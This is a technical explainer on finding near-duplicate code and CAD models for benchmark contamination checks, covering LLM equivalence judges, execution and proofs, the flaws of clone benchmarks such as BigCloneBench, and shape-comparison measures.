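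Strong models now handle small rewrites well. Saghatchian and colleagues applied one to five automatic changes to MBPP programs, such as renaming a variable, turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or swapping plus and minus signs. The open model Qwen3-235B judged 99.7% of 4,500 pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 88.0% when the prompt had neither an instruction to reason step by step nor a worked example.

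Code that people wrote independently is harder. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, paired contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model but the best of the nine they tested in full, recognized 80% of the equivalent Python pairs and 93% of the non-equivalent ones. It did about as well across languages, recognizing 81–85% of equivalent pairs. On the hardest problems, it accepted only 54% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 33% of the others. It also changed its answer between three identical runs for 18% of pairs. (The labels come from contest tests again, so some of its apparent errors may be correct.)

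Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model judging code equivalence is biased toward one answer. In the test by Saghatchian and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano scored 55% by rejecting nearly every pair, and it recognized only 12% of the equivalent ones. Mistral-7B had the opposite bias in the study by Sun and colleagues, accepting every equivalent pair and about 98% of the non-equivalent ones. If used to detect contamination, GPT-4.1-nano would miss most duplicates, and Mistral-7B would flag nearly the whole corpus.

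A judge should match the renamed loop and reject the even-squares loop, and strong models now handle both kinds of change well. The closed formula takes more care because it involves both an algebraic identity and limits on the values a variable can take. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026), which studies tiny deliberate changes to programs, lists 19 errors where the model missed an algebraic identity, and others where it ignored limits on a variable's values. The identity here is so well known, though, that a current model would probably recognize it.

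### Running both programs

Execution replaces opinion with evidence. The tester gives both programs the same inputs, runs them in isolation with a time limit, and compares the results. For the sum of squares, this gives:

| n | Original loop | Renamed loop | Closed formula | Even-squares loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
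| 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 2.0 | error | error | 5.0 | error |

The loop and the closed formula agree for every whole number from 0 upwards, as proved earlier, but differ at −2. They also differ at 2.0, because Python's range function doesn't accept decimal numbers. Whether they are equivalent therefore depends on which inputs count. The task asks for a sum from 1 to n, which suggests that n is a positive whole number, and the two programs are equivalent on those inputs. A tester who included −2 would wrongly pass the duplicate as new, while one who tried only −1 and 0 would wrongly count the even-squares loop as a duplicate too.

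Kachroo and colleagues define equivalence in terms of four things: the allowed inputs, the behaviour to compare, the assumptions about the surroundings (such as files, clocks and libraries) and the time limit. Two programs are equivalent if they show the same behaviour on every allowed input under those conditions. The tester has to fix all four before running anything, because otherwise it would be easy to explain away an inconvenient difference.

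**Choosing the inputs.** A common method is fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of inputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used it to check whether programs rewritten by language models still behaved the same. They reused input rules that GPT-4 had proposed and people had checked, then ran 2,000 inputs per function or 1,000 per full program. Of 933 rewrites that changed a program's behaviour, 202 (about 22%) still passed their benchmark's own tests. The share missed was almost the same for APPS, which supplies about 21 tests per problem, as for MBPP, which supplies 3.

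Two programs can agree on thousands of random inputs and still differ on rare ones. If they differ on a share ε of the inputs, they agree on all N random inputs with probability (1 − ε)^N. With 2,000 inputs, the test misses a difference that affects one input in a thousand 14% of the time, and a difference that affects one in ten thousand 82% of the time.

A language model can look for such cases by reading the code. In *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, Allamanis and Yin (2025) gave a model two programs, had it write inputs that might separate them, showed it the outputs and let it try again. This disproved equivalence for about 18% of the solutions that a benchmark's own tests had accepted as equivalent to the reference. Some differences didn't matter, such as when two prime-number checkers disagreed about negative numbers or two functions returned the same items in a different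 order. They used another model to filter these out, so the procedure still relies partly on judgement.

**Side effects.** Comparing only return values would misjudge a pair of functions where one sorts a list in place and the other returns a sorted copy. Kachroo and colleagues describe a fix for the web framework Django that returned the same value as the reference fix but cleared only the default database's cache. They recommend also comparing errors, changed arguments, written files and other outside effects. Programs that use random numbers or the current time need a fixed seed or clock, or two runs of the same program may give different results.

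**Code that will not run.** Dristi and Dwyer dropped 19% of their rewrites because of compilation errors and timeouts, even though the programs were self-contained. Fragments in a training corpus often lack their imports, data or helper functions, so the losses would probably be larger. For code that won't run, Kachroo and colleagues have two copies of a language model each predict what one program does on a given input, without seeing the other program. Fixed rules then label the pair "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear". In a test on code that did run, the method disputed 230 labels in *EquiBench*, and execution confirmed 216 of those disputes. Kachroo and colleagues didn't audit the pairs whose labels the method didn't dispute, so its recall is unknown.

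Contamination checks may need a looser standard than strict equivalence. Two accepted solutions to the same contest problem may differ on an input that the website never tested, but a model that memorized either one would still pass. A more direct check is to run the program from the training data on the benchmark's own tests. If it passes, a memorized copy would earn the point, even if the tests are weak, because the same tests produce the score. This only works if the program takes its input in the form the tests use, or if someone writes a short adapter.

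### Proving equivalence

In restricted cases, a solver can check two programs on all inputs at once. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, or shows that none exist. The tester uses it to search for an allowed input on which the two programs' outputs differ. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent.

Loops are the main obstacle, because the solver needs a statement that stays true on every pass. For the sum of squares, the earlier proof provides one: after i passes, the total equals the closed formula evaluated at i. If the conditions allow negative n, the solver can return −2 as a counterexample.

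Finding such statements used to need an expert, but language models can now do much of the work. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models to write proofs for 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages. A proof checker checked each step with help from a solver. It accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first and 80% after the models revised them using its feedback. The two strongest models ended above 97%. Models could leave steps as assumptions for the solver to confirm, so an accepted proof was not always entirely the model's own work. On the tasks that both completed, GPT-6.1-Sol left about 7% of the code to such assumptions and GPT-6-Luna about 77%.

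The same experiment gives a reason not to trust a judge's explanation by itself. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called two versions of a graphics program equivalent, but its explanation included the false claim that two variables always matched at the start of the outer loop. In a sample run, their values were (0, 0) in one version and (5, 0) in the other. The checker would have rejected that step, but a reader could easily miss the error. Large real programs, with their libraries and outside effects, are much harder to prove equivalent than these small examples.

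### Choosing a detector

The choice depends first on the definition of sameness and then on the size of the corpus.

| Definition of "the same" | A few thousand programs | A full training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Identical artifact | hash, with names and numbers kept | the same hash |
| Same behaviour | run all pairs on shared inputs; use a solver where the language allows | retrieve candidates by embedding, then run them or ask a judge |
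| Same template, other parameters | Dolos or another syntax-tree tool | hash with numbers masked, then MinHash on masked code |
| Training task contains or solves the test task | LLM judge, with execution where possible | retrieve candidates by embedding, then ask a judge |
| Same underlying skill | LLM judge, with hand-checked examples | judge a sample, since nearly everything may match |

Some tools struggle with even a few thousand files. Dolos, for example, compares every pair of files and slows noticeably above 1,000, according to Maertens and colleagues. Its automatic threshold also relies on all the files being solutions to the same assignment, so it isn't suitable for a mixed training corpus.

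Finding duplicates by execution can scale to large training sets because each training function only has to be run once. A tester runs it on a fixed list of inputs and stores a hash of the outputs, so functions with equal results get the same hash. Functions with different argument types need separate lists. Functions with very simple outputs, such as True and False, need many inputs to avoid accidental matches.

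The programming language also limits the options. Hashing and syntax-tree tools compare only programs written in the same language, and they need a parser for it. The library that Dolos uses has parsers for more than 130 languages. If the test is in Python and the corpus is in Java, the remaining options are embeddings, a judge and execution. If the language is obscure or proprietary, with no parser and no way to run the code, a tester may have only text comparison and a judge, and should try the judge on known pairs in that language before relying on it.

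## Testing a detector on labelled clone pairs

When a detector finds no near-duplicates, that is good evidence that a test is clean if the detector normally finds 95% of duplicates, but almost no evidence if it normally finds 5%. Measuring this share, called recall, requires pairs of programs already labelled as clones or non-clones, and clone researchers have been building such sets for more than a decade.

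Let B be the set of true clone pairs in a corpus and D the set of pairs that a detector reports. Then

recall = |D ∩ B| / |B|

precision = |D ∩ B| / |D|

Recall is hard to measure because B has to include the clones that no tool finds. In an early benchmark by Bellon and colleagues, people checked 2% of the combined output of six detectors, which took 77 hours. Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones*, object that such a benchmark leaves out every clone that all the tools missed. Suppose a corpus has 100 clones, of which one tool finds 60 and another finds 50, and together they find 80. The benchmark then contains 80 clones, so the first tool's recall appears to be 75% when it is 60%.

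Precision is hard to measure because most of the pairs that a detector reports have no label. Suppose it reports 1,000 pairs, of which 300 are known clones, 50 are known non-clones and 650 are unlabelled. Its precision is between 30%, if none of the unlabelled pairs are clones, and 95%, if they all are. Svajlenko and colleagues also suggest an estimate from the labelled pairs alone, here 300/350 or 86%, but this assumes that the same proportion of the unlabelled pairs are clones.

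### How judges and software made BigCloneBench

Svajlenko and colleagues built BigCloneBench, which became the standard test for Java clone detectors, without using a clone detector. They started with 25,000 open-source projects containing 24 million methods (Java's name for functions). For each of several common functionalities, such as copying a file, they followed the same steps:

1. They wrote down the minimum that a method must do to count.
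2. They collected short sample implementations.
3. They searched the projects for keywords and code patterns typical of such implementations.
4. Judges marked each method found as implementing the functionality or not.
5. Software paired every accepted method with every other one, and labelled all these pairs as clones. It labelled each pairing of a sample with a rejected method as a non-clone.

For bubble sort, the search found 551 methods with a line that copies one array item over its neighbour. The judges accepted 163 of them.

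The first release covered ten functionalities and the second 43. For the first, three judges spent 216 hours on about 60,000 methods, or 13 seconds per method. Automatically pairing the accepted methods then produced six million clone pairs, which would have taken more than 21,000 hours to judge at the same pace. But automatic pairing also multiplies mistakes. A thousand accepted methods make 499,500 pairs, and one wrongly accepted method makes 999 of them false. In the talk *Clone Detection and Benchmarking in Big Code*, Roy (2018), one of the benchmark's creators, describes "more than eight million manually validated clone pairs", but the judges validated individual methods rather than pairs.

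The more serious problem is that judges accepted any method that included the functionality, whatever else it did. In an example from *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025), BigCloneBench counts two methods as clones even though one copies a file to a local folder and the other connects to a server, copies a file there and disconnects.

### Why nearly all the pairs look different

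BigCloneBench sorts its Type 3 and Type 4 clones by the proportion of lines they share. The software normalizes each method, masking all names and literal values. It then calculates the share of each method's lines that also occur in the other and uses the smaller share as the score. Pairs scoring from 0.7 up to 1 are "strong" Type 3 clones, and those from 0.5 up to 0.7 are "moderate". Pairs below 0.5 go into a single band for weak Type 3 and Type 4 clones, because the two types have no agreed boundary. The original sum-of-squares loop and the closed formula share only their first line, one of the loop's five, so they score 0.2 and would fall in this band.

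In *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022) report that the weakest band holds 98.2% of the clone pairs. This is almost inevitable when every method is paired with every other. For example, if 1,000 methods for copying a file consist of 100 independent versions with ten near-identical copies of each, every method closely resembles nine others and differs from the remaining 990. Fewer than 1% of the pairs then look alike, even though every method has near-identical copies. Differences in length lower the scores further. If a 40-line method contains all ten lines of a shorter one, the pair scores only 0.25.

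### The audits

In *BigCloneBench considered harmful for machine learning* (2022), Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found that 86% of a sample from the weakest band were not clones. For a larger study in 2025, they checked a stratified sample of 406 pairs and estimated that 93.9% (interval 91.5% to 96.2%) were mislabelled if "clone" means that both methods have the same main function. They also reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and found that 139 used it to evaluate semantic clone detection, so the wrong labels may invalidate those papers' results.

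Under that definition, a perfect detector would report only about 6% of the pairs in the weakest band, and that would be its measured recall there. A detector with 95% recall on the same pairs must be responding to something other than what the definition covers.

The labels may well be correct under a definition that only requires both methods to copy a file at some point. They are of little use for finding contamination, though, because two methods that each copy a file as a step in different tasks don't solve each other's tasks, and usually neither contains the other.

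Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul don't extend their criticism to Types 1 to 3. They consider BigCloneBench valid for testing whether detectors find textually similar code, which they describe as its intended purpose. Its creators built it mainly to test detectors on very large collections of code, but in 2014 they also called it "ideal for evaluating semantic clone detectors". Some researchers still agree. *MAGNET* (2025), which describes a neural clone detector, calls the benchmark well suited to semantic clones because most of its pairs are in the weakest band, which is the band that failed the audits.

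A tester can therefore use BigCloneBench to check whether a hashing or token-based tool finds copied and lightly edited methods, but should report recall separately for each band. In *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection* (Heinze, 2026), NiCad, a tool designed to find near-copies, has a recall of 0.01 on a standard subset that mixes all the bands. That figure doesn't show how well NiCad finds near-copies, because they make up so few of the pairs.

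### The F1 trap

Many papers combine precision P and recall R into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector that labels every pair a clone has a recall of 1. Its precision is the share p of pairs that are clones, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). The second release of BigCloneBench has about 8.6 million clone pairs and 279,000 non-clone pairs, so p is about 0.97 and this useless detector gets an F1 score of 0.98.

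The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this trap. Let TP and TN be the numbers of clones and non-clones that a detector labels correctly, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed clones. Then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that guesses. If the answer is always "clone", TN and FN are both 0, so the top of the fraction is 0. (The bottom is 0 too, and by convention the coefficient then counts as 0.)

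An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of clones in the dataset. Always answering "clone" scores 0.67 on a balanced set and 0.13 on a set where 6.7% of pairs are clones. Kitsios and colleagues trained three detectors on BigCloneBench and tested them on a balanced set of pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The detectors were right about only 49–51% of the pairs, no better than chance, but their F1 scores were still 0.64 to 0.66, close to the score for always answering "clone".

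### Matching names instead of functions

Neural detectors can get a high F1 score on BigCloneBench even when few of the pairs are clones. Yu and colleagues used a popular subset in which only 13.7% of pairs are clones. Always answering "clone" would give an F1 of 0.24 on this subset, but the neural detectors they tested scored 0.93 or more.

To find out how, they built a deliberately bad detector, a simple linear model that receives an unordered list of the names and statement types in each method. The list doesn't record the order of the statements or which loop contains which line. The model scored 0.93, the same as ASTNN, a neural detector that processes the whole syntax tree. On OJClone, a set of student solutions to programming exercises, the linear model scored 0.70 and ASTNN scored 0.98.

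The difference comes from the names that programmers use. Yu and colleagues compared the 20 most frequent names for each functionality and found that the average Jaccard similarity between two functionalities was 0.038 in BigCloneBench and 0.469 in OJClone. Students in OJClone call their loop variables i and j in almost any exercise, whereas in BigCloneBench a name such as FTPClient nearly identifies the functionality. Yu and colleagues attribute BigCloneBench's low overlap to its keyword search, which never passed methods with unusual names to the judges.

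They then masked many of the names. The linear model failed on the masked version, while the neural detectors still did well when trained on it. But neural detectors trained on the original benchmark also failed on the masked version, apparently because they had relied on names. A detector used to check for contamination shouldn't depend on names, because rewritten solutions often use different ones.

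### Detectors on unfamiliar code

Researchers usually split the pairs at random to test these detectors, which creates a contamination problem of its own because a detector may train on some methods that copy files and then be tested on others. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities*, asked whether detectors learn to recognize clones in general or only the particular functionalities in their training data.

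Heinze describes two earlier attempts to separate training from testing within BigCloneBench. Sonnekalb and colleagues tested a version of the neural model CodeBERT that had been trained to detect clones. When they removed repeated code and shared functionalities from the test pairs, its recall fell from 0.96 to 0.52 on one test set and 0.33 on another. Schäfer and colleagues trained and tested a different detector on separate functionalities, and its F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.72.

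Heinze trained five neural detectors on BigCloneBench and tested them on four other datasets. The average F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.53. The table gives the results for CodeBERT and for NIL, a conventional tool that compares token sequences and needs no training.

| Test data | Source of the pairs | Share that are clones | CodeBERT: recall, precision | NIL: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
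| BigCloneBench subset | open-source projects, grouped by functionality | 14% | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.01, 0.91 |
| SemanticCloneBench | Stack Overflow answers | 50% | 0.74, 0.54 | 0.14, 0.99 |
| SeSaMe | open-source methods with similar documentation, rated by people | 11% | 0.94, 0.15 | 0.53, 1.00 |
| FEMPD | open-source methods, tested and then checked by people | 61% | 0.97, 0.62 | 0.34, 0.66 |
| Project CodeNet | contest solutions | 50% | 0.81, 0.53 | 0.19, 0.87 |

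Flagging pairs at random gives a precision equal to the share of pairs that are clones. Outside BigCloneBench, CodeBERT's precision was at most four points above this baseline. On SeSaMe it had a recall of 0.94, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the non-clones. NIL missed many clones, but the pairs it flagged were rarely non-clones, except on FEMPD. Heinze also varied the detection thresholds and found that NiCad separated clones from non-clones better than any neural detector on three of the four new datasets.

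Language models that haven't been trained specifically on clone pairs seem to generalize better to unseen functionalities than detectors that have. Kitsios and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two other models, all now well out of date, one example of a clone pair and one of a non-clone pair. The models' F1 scores fell by an average of 3 points when the examples came from a different functionality than the pair being tested. Detectors trained on clone pairs lost an average of 31 points on unseen functionalities.

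But the language models' scores on BigCloneBench were already low, at 0.70 or less, while on OJClone they were between 0.95 and 0.99. At least some of the "errors" on BigCloneBench were probably correct answers. Kitsios and colleagues inspected 37 file-copying pairs that the benchmark labelled as clones but one of their trained detectors rejected. In 33 of them, the two methods didn't share a main purpose, so the detector was right under the stricter definition.

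### Are contest pairs better, or just easier?

Programming contests and exercises supply labelled pairs without anyone having to search for clones or judge them. Two accepted solutions to the same problem count as clones, and solutions to different problems count as non-clones. Each program is written to solve one problem, so its main function is rarely in doubt. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) notes that contest solutions are also complete programs that a tester can compile and run, while the methods in BigCloneBench lack the surrounding classes and libraries. A tester can therefore rewrite a contest solution and run the new version to check that it still behaves the same way.

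In Ebrahim and Joy's comparison, embedding models reach an AUC near 1.0 on contest pairs and about 0.75 on BigCloneBench. AUC is the chance that a clone pair scores higher than a non-clone pair, so random guessing gives 0.5.

Better labels could account for much of the gap. Suppose that a share m of the pairs labelled as clones are really unrelated and score like the non-clones. A perfect detector then ranks every real clone above the non-clones but only breaks even on the rest, so

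AUC = (1 − m) + m/2 = 1 − m/2

The result is 0.53 when m is 0.939, the audit's estimate. The embedding models did better than that on BigCloneBench, which suggests that they also respond to something the mislabelled pairs share, such as file-handling vocabulary.

But contest sets also have non-clones that are easier to recognise. A program that finds the shortest route through a maze and one that checks for palindromes differ in their input, structure and most of their operations, and an embedding can separate them by subject alone. In the original BigCloneBench, the methods rejected as non-clones had all matched a search for the same functionality, so they often resemble the samples of that functionality.

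FEMPD is a set of method pairs with hard non-clones and careful labels. Its developers grouped open-source methods by their argument and return types, then generated tests from each method and ran them on the others. When two methods passed each other's tests, people examined the pair and decided whether the methods were truly equivalent. The non-clones are therefore pairs that passed these tests without being equivalent. All eight detectors in Heinze's comparison had a precision between 0.62 and 0.70 on this set, where random flagging would score 0.61.

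So both explanations are probably right, but we can't tell from the two AUC figures alone how much each contributes. A fairer test would keep the contest clones but replace the non-clones with rejected solutions to the same problem, which look similar but fail on some input. Familiarity with the solutions may also contribute, since contest solutions are widely available online, and Kitsios and colleagues warn that language models may have memorized some of those in OJClone.

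A near-perfect score on contest pairs therefore shows that a detector can tell different subjects apart. Testers need a separate measurement to find out whether it can also distinguish closely related tasks, such as summing all squares and summing only even squares.

### Building a calibration set

Results don't carry over reliably even between two kinds of code in the same project. *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (2026) describes a test of six clone detectors on a related task, finding pieces of code that correspond to each other in a redesign. Five of the six had F1 scores that were, on average, 0.06 to 0.17 lower on test code than on production code. Precision also depended on what counted as a correct match. On test code, one detector's precision was 0.63 for genuine clones and 0.31 for corresponding code.

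It is therefore safer to build a small calibration set, a few hundred labelled pairs that match the tester's own corpus and definition. This could work as follows:

1. **Write the definition.** Include borderline examples, such as a training program that contains the test solution as one step, and say which inputs count.
2. **Sample real pairs.** For about 50 test tasks, take some of the closest training items by embedding, some by text overlap and some at random from lower in the rankings. Record each pair's chance of selection, so that the results can be weighted later. Sampling only what the detector flags would repeat the fault in Bellon's benchmark, while 500 purely random pairs would probably contain no duplicates at all.
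3. **Plant rewrites.** Add new versions of test solutions to the corpus: some with different names, some restructured, some in another language, and some buried in longer programs. Ask a few programmers to solve the task from its description alone, since edited copies tend to keep traces of the original. Run every version on the task's tests to confirm that it works.
4. **Add hard negatives.** Change one condition or operator in a solution, or choose a task with a similar description and a different answer. Keep the pair only after finding an allowed input on which the outputs differ, and check that it isn't a duplicate under a broader definition.
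5. **Use several judges.** Have at least three people label the pairs independently, without seeing the detector's scores or knowing which pairs are planted. Record how often they agree before they discuss the disputed pairs.
6. **Separate tuning from testing.** Choose the detector's threshold on half of the tasks and measure its performance on the other half. Keep all pairs from one task on the same side.

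The planted rewrites should go through the whole pipeline, including the fast search that selects candidates, because testing the LLM judge alone would not count the rewrites that the search misses. If the search finds 80% of the planted rewrites and the judge recognizes 95% of those, the overall recall is 76%.

Raw agreement between judges can be misleading when duplicates are rare. Suppose that two judges each mark 10 of 100 pairs as duplicates, but only five of these are the same pairs. They agree on 90 of the 100 pairs, which sounds good. Two judges who marked 10 pairs each at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p₀, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

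κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa this low usually means that the definition needs work. (Fleiss' kappa does the same job for three or more judges.)

Small sets also give imprecise estimates of recall. If a detector finds 54 of 60 planted rewrites, its recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 95%. Recall on the real pairs should be measured separately, since planted rewrites may be easier or harder to find than the duplicates already in the corpus. Each estimate should come with its interval, because any later correction for missed duplicates depends on it.

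A detector's precision will be lower in the corpus than on the calibration set, because duplicates are much rarer there. A detector that finds 90% of duplicates and wrongly flags 1% of other pairs has 99% precision on a set with equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates. If only one candidate pair in 1,000 is a duplicate, the detector correctly flags 0.9 pairs per 1,000 and wrongly flags about 10, so its precision falls to 8%. A tester should therefore report recall and the false alarm rate from the calibration set, and measure precision by checking a random sample of the pairs flagged in the corpus.

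## Finding near-duplicate CAD models

Software can compare two CAD models in at least four forms: their construction sequences, the B-reps of the finished solids, points on their surfaces, and rendered images. Each form leaves something out, so two models can match in one form and differ in another.

Take a plate of 100 by 60 by 10 mm with a 10 mm hole through the middle. Both of these scripts build it in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD:

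```python
# one sketch
cq.Workplane("XY").rect(100, 60).circle(5).extrude(10)

# plate first, then the hole
cq.Workplane("XY").rect(100, 60).extrude(10).faces(">Z").workplane().hole(10)
```

Two CAD scripts can produce identical solids through different steps. One draws a circle inside a rectangle and extrudes the area between them, while the other extrudes a plain rectangular plate and then drills a hole through it.

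### Construction sequences

The usual test for construction sequences follows *SkexGen* (Xu, Willis and colleagues, 2022), which removed duplicates before training a CAD generator. *TraceCAD* did the same. It normalized each sequence, rounded its numbers to 64 levels, joined the sketch and extrusion parts, and hashed the result with SHA-256. Among models with the same hash, it kept only the one whose identifier comes first alphabetically.

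*CADDesigner* (2025), which describes a CAD agent, also follows SkexGen in removing duplicates. All three used DeepCAD, a public dataset of 178,238 models built from sketches and extrusions. *Extrusion Segmentation Strategy to improve CAD Reconstruction from Point Cloud* (2026) reports that many DeepCAD models resemble plain boxes, cylinders and other prisms, which makes repeats more likely.

The two plate scripts get different hashes. Each draws four lines and a circle, but the first has one extrusion and the second has two. If the sequences follow a fixed ordering convention, a hash can ignore some differences in drawing order, but not a difference in the number of extrusions. *DeepCAD* (Wu, Xiao and Zheng, 2021), for example, starts every outline at its bottom-left corner and lists the curves counterclockwise, so it doesn't matter which corner of the rectangle the designer drew first.

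Rounding causes another problem. Suppose that the 64 levels divide the plate's length into bins of 1.5625 mm, with a boundary at exactly 50 mm. Moving the hole's centre from 49.9 to 50.1 mm changes the hash, while moving it from 50.4 to 51.2 mm, four times as far, doesn't. Small changes add up in longer sequences. If ten numbers each shift by 0.1 mm, and their positions within the bins are random, the chance that none of them crosses a boundary is

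(1 − 0.1/1.5625)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

so the hash would miss nearly half of these almost exact copies. A tester can catch some of them by hashing again with the bins shifted by half a step and accepting a match on either hash.

### Boundary representations

A rectangular plate with a round hole through it has six flat faces and one cylindrical face, the wall of the hole, however the designer built it. Comparing boundary representations (B-reps) therefore matches two models of the plate even if they were built in different ways.

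*AutoBrep* compares scaled area and volume only among parts with the same name, counts and surface types, which avoids trillions of comparisons. It applied this rule to single parts from ABC, a large collection of CAD models from the online service Onshape, and removed 58% of them.

This rule separates the drilled plate from a plain one. The plain plate has no cylindrical face and fewer edges, so it falls into another group, and its volume also differs by 1.3%. But if the names match, the rule groups the original with any plate whose hole is 5 to 13 mm across, because the area and volume stay within 1% of the original's, even though these plates may need different bolts.

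The counts also depend on the software. *AutoBrep* splits each closed surface in its training data along a seam, which turns the wall of the hole into two half-cylinders. A program that leaves the wall whole would produce different counts for the same plate. To avoid this, a tester can rebuild or convert every model with the same software before counting.

A more detailed check compares how the faces connect. *Rethinking Human Intent-to-CAD* (Zhang, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses this to score generated models during training. The check represents each face as a node, joins neighbouring faces with edges, and counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Removing the hole from the plate takes three changes: deleting the node for the hole's wall and the two edges that join it to the top and bottom faces. Widening the hole takes none, so dimensions still have to be compared too.

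### Surface points

The DeepCAD dataset comes from ABC, which contains duplicates. Before using it, Wu and colleagues found the nearest training shape to each test shape by Chamfer distance. They discarded the test shape if this distance was below a threshold, whose value they don't give. The filter removes overlap between the test and training sets, but not repeats within the training set.

With A and B as the sets of points sampled from two surfaces, the common squared version of Chamfer distance is

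CD(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σₐ min_b ‖a − b‖² + (1/|B|) Σ_b minₐ ‖b − a‖²

The first term averages the squared distance from each point in A to its nearest point in B. The second term does the same from B to A.

A small hole has little effect on such an average. The wall of the hole makes up 2.0% of the drilled plate's surface, and its squared distance to the plain plate averages 8.3 mm². In the other direction, the two discs that cover the hole make up 1.0% of the plain plate's surface, with an average of 4.2 mm². With unlimited points, the Chamfer distance between the plates would be

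0.020 × 8.3 + 0.010 × 4.2 ≈ 0.21 mm²

Random sampling alone produces a much larger distance. Wu and colleagues score reconstructions using 2,000 points per shape, or about one point for every 7.7 mm² of the plate's surface. The average squared distance to the nearest random point is roughly that area divided by π, or 2.4 mm². Two samples of the same drilled plate would therefore be about 4.9 mm² apart, and leaving out the hole would raise this to only about 5.1 mm². A threshold high enough to reliably match two samples of the drilled plate would often match the drilled plate with the plain one too. With 100,000 points, the distance from sampling alone falls to about 0.1 mm², and the hole becomes easy to detect.

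Hausdorff distance, which *TraceCAD* also reports, uses the largest gap between the two shapes instead of the average. It is 5 mm between the drilled and plain plates, whatever the plate's size. It needs dense sampling because random point placement alone can produce a gap of 4 to 5 mm with 2,000 points, compared with less than 1 mm with 100,000.

### Shared volume

IoU compares solids rather than surfaces:

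IoU(A, B) = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

The plain plate has a volume of 60,000 mm³, and the hole removes π × 5² × 10 ≈ 785 mm³. The drilled plate lies entirely inside the plain one, so their IoU is 59,215/60,000 ≈ 0.987. By this measure they are nearly identical, although only the drilled plate can take a bolt.

More generally, removing a feature of volume v from a solid of volume V gives an IoU of 1 − v/V. The same hole in a plate twice as long and twice as wide gives 0.997. A threshold of 0.99 would class the two small plates as different but the two large ones as duplicates, although the missing hole matters just as much in both.

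Comparisons of points and of volumes both depend on how the shapes are lined up. Two copies of the drilled plate with the same centre have an IoU of only 0.42 if one lies lengthwise and the other crosswise. *TraceCAD* therefore centres the shapes, scales them to fit the same cube and applies iterative closest point, a method that repeatedly pairs nearby points and moves one shape to bring the pairs closer. This method can produce a poor fit if the starting position is far from the right one. For boxy parts, a tester can run it from each of the 24 ways of turning a cube onto itself and keep the best result.

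Scaling removes real differences in size. A half-size plate, with a 5 mm hole, has an IoU of 0.12 with the original when their centres coincide, but 1 after scaling. That match is correct if the test ignores size, but if the prompt specifies a 100 mm plate, the two plates share only a template.

Mirroring the drilled plate gives the same plate. Even if the hole were off-centre, turning the mirrored plate over would restore the original. But if the hole is countersunk (widened on one face so that a screw head can sit flush) and lies on neither centre line of the plate, no rotation turns the part into its mirror image, just as no rotation turns a left glove into a right one. The two versions still have the same area, volume and face counts.

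The table compares the drilled plate with several variants. In the last row, a countersink widens the hole from 10 to 20 mm over a depth of 5 mm.

| Change | Six-bit sequence hash | *AutoBrep*'s rule, if names match | IoU | Would the new part fit in place of the old one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole drilled in a second step | no match | match | 1 | yes |
| Hole left out | no match | no match | 0.987 | no |
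| Hole widened to 12 mm | may match | match | 0.994 | only with a loose fit |
| Plate at half size | match | match | 0.12, or 1 after scaling | no |
| Plate turned by 90° | no match | match | 0.42, or 1 after alignment | yes |
| Off-centre countersunk hole, mirrored | no match | match | 0.98 at the best alignment | no |

No single IoU threshold classifies every row correctly. The plate with the widened hole scores higher than the one with the missing hole, and the turned plate scores lower than both until software aligns it.

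### Rendered images

Comparing images is useful when the files have no construction sequence or come from incompatible programs. Zhang and colleagues did this to clean HiCAD, a dataset that pairs DeepCAD models with text descriptions and drawings. They produced a drawing of each model in a hand-drawn style, embedded the drawings with the image model DINOv3, and counted two models as duplicates if the similarity between their embeddings was above 0.99. The finished dataset has 90,626 models, about half as many as DeepCAD, although other preparation steps may also have removed some.

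The drawings leave out hidden lines, to imitate what a person would sketch. This makes sense if the task is to build a CAD model from such a drawing, since two parts that look alike would give the same input. Comparing the drawings is less reliable for deciding whether the parts themselves are the same. In a standard isometric view of the plate, angled down about 35°, the line of sight reaches only 7 mm into the hole. A hole 8 mm deep would look exactly like one that goes all the way through, and a pocket cut into the underside wouldn't appear.

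Rotating a part can also change its picture enough to hide a match. For its test images, *TraceCAD* estimates the part's main axes from points inside the solid and positions the camera relative to them. The same approach would make pictures of rotated copies more alike. Views from six sides would reveal the underside pocket, and a cross-section through the hole would show its depth.

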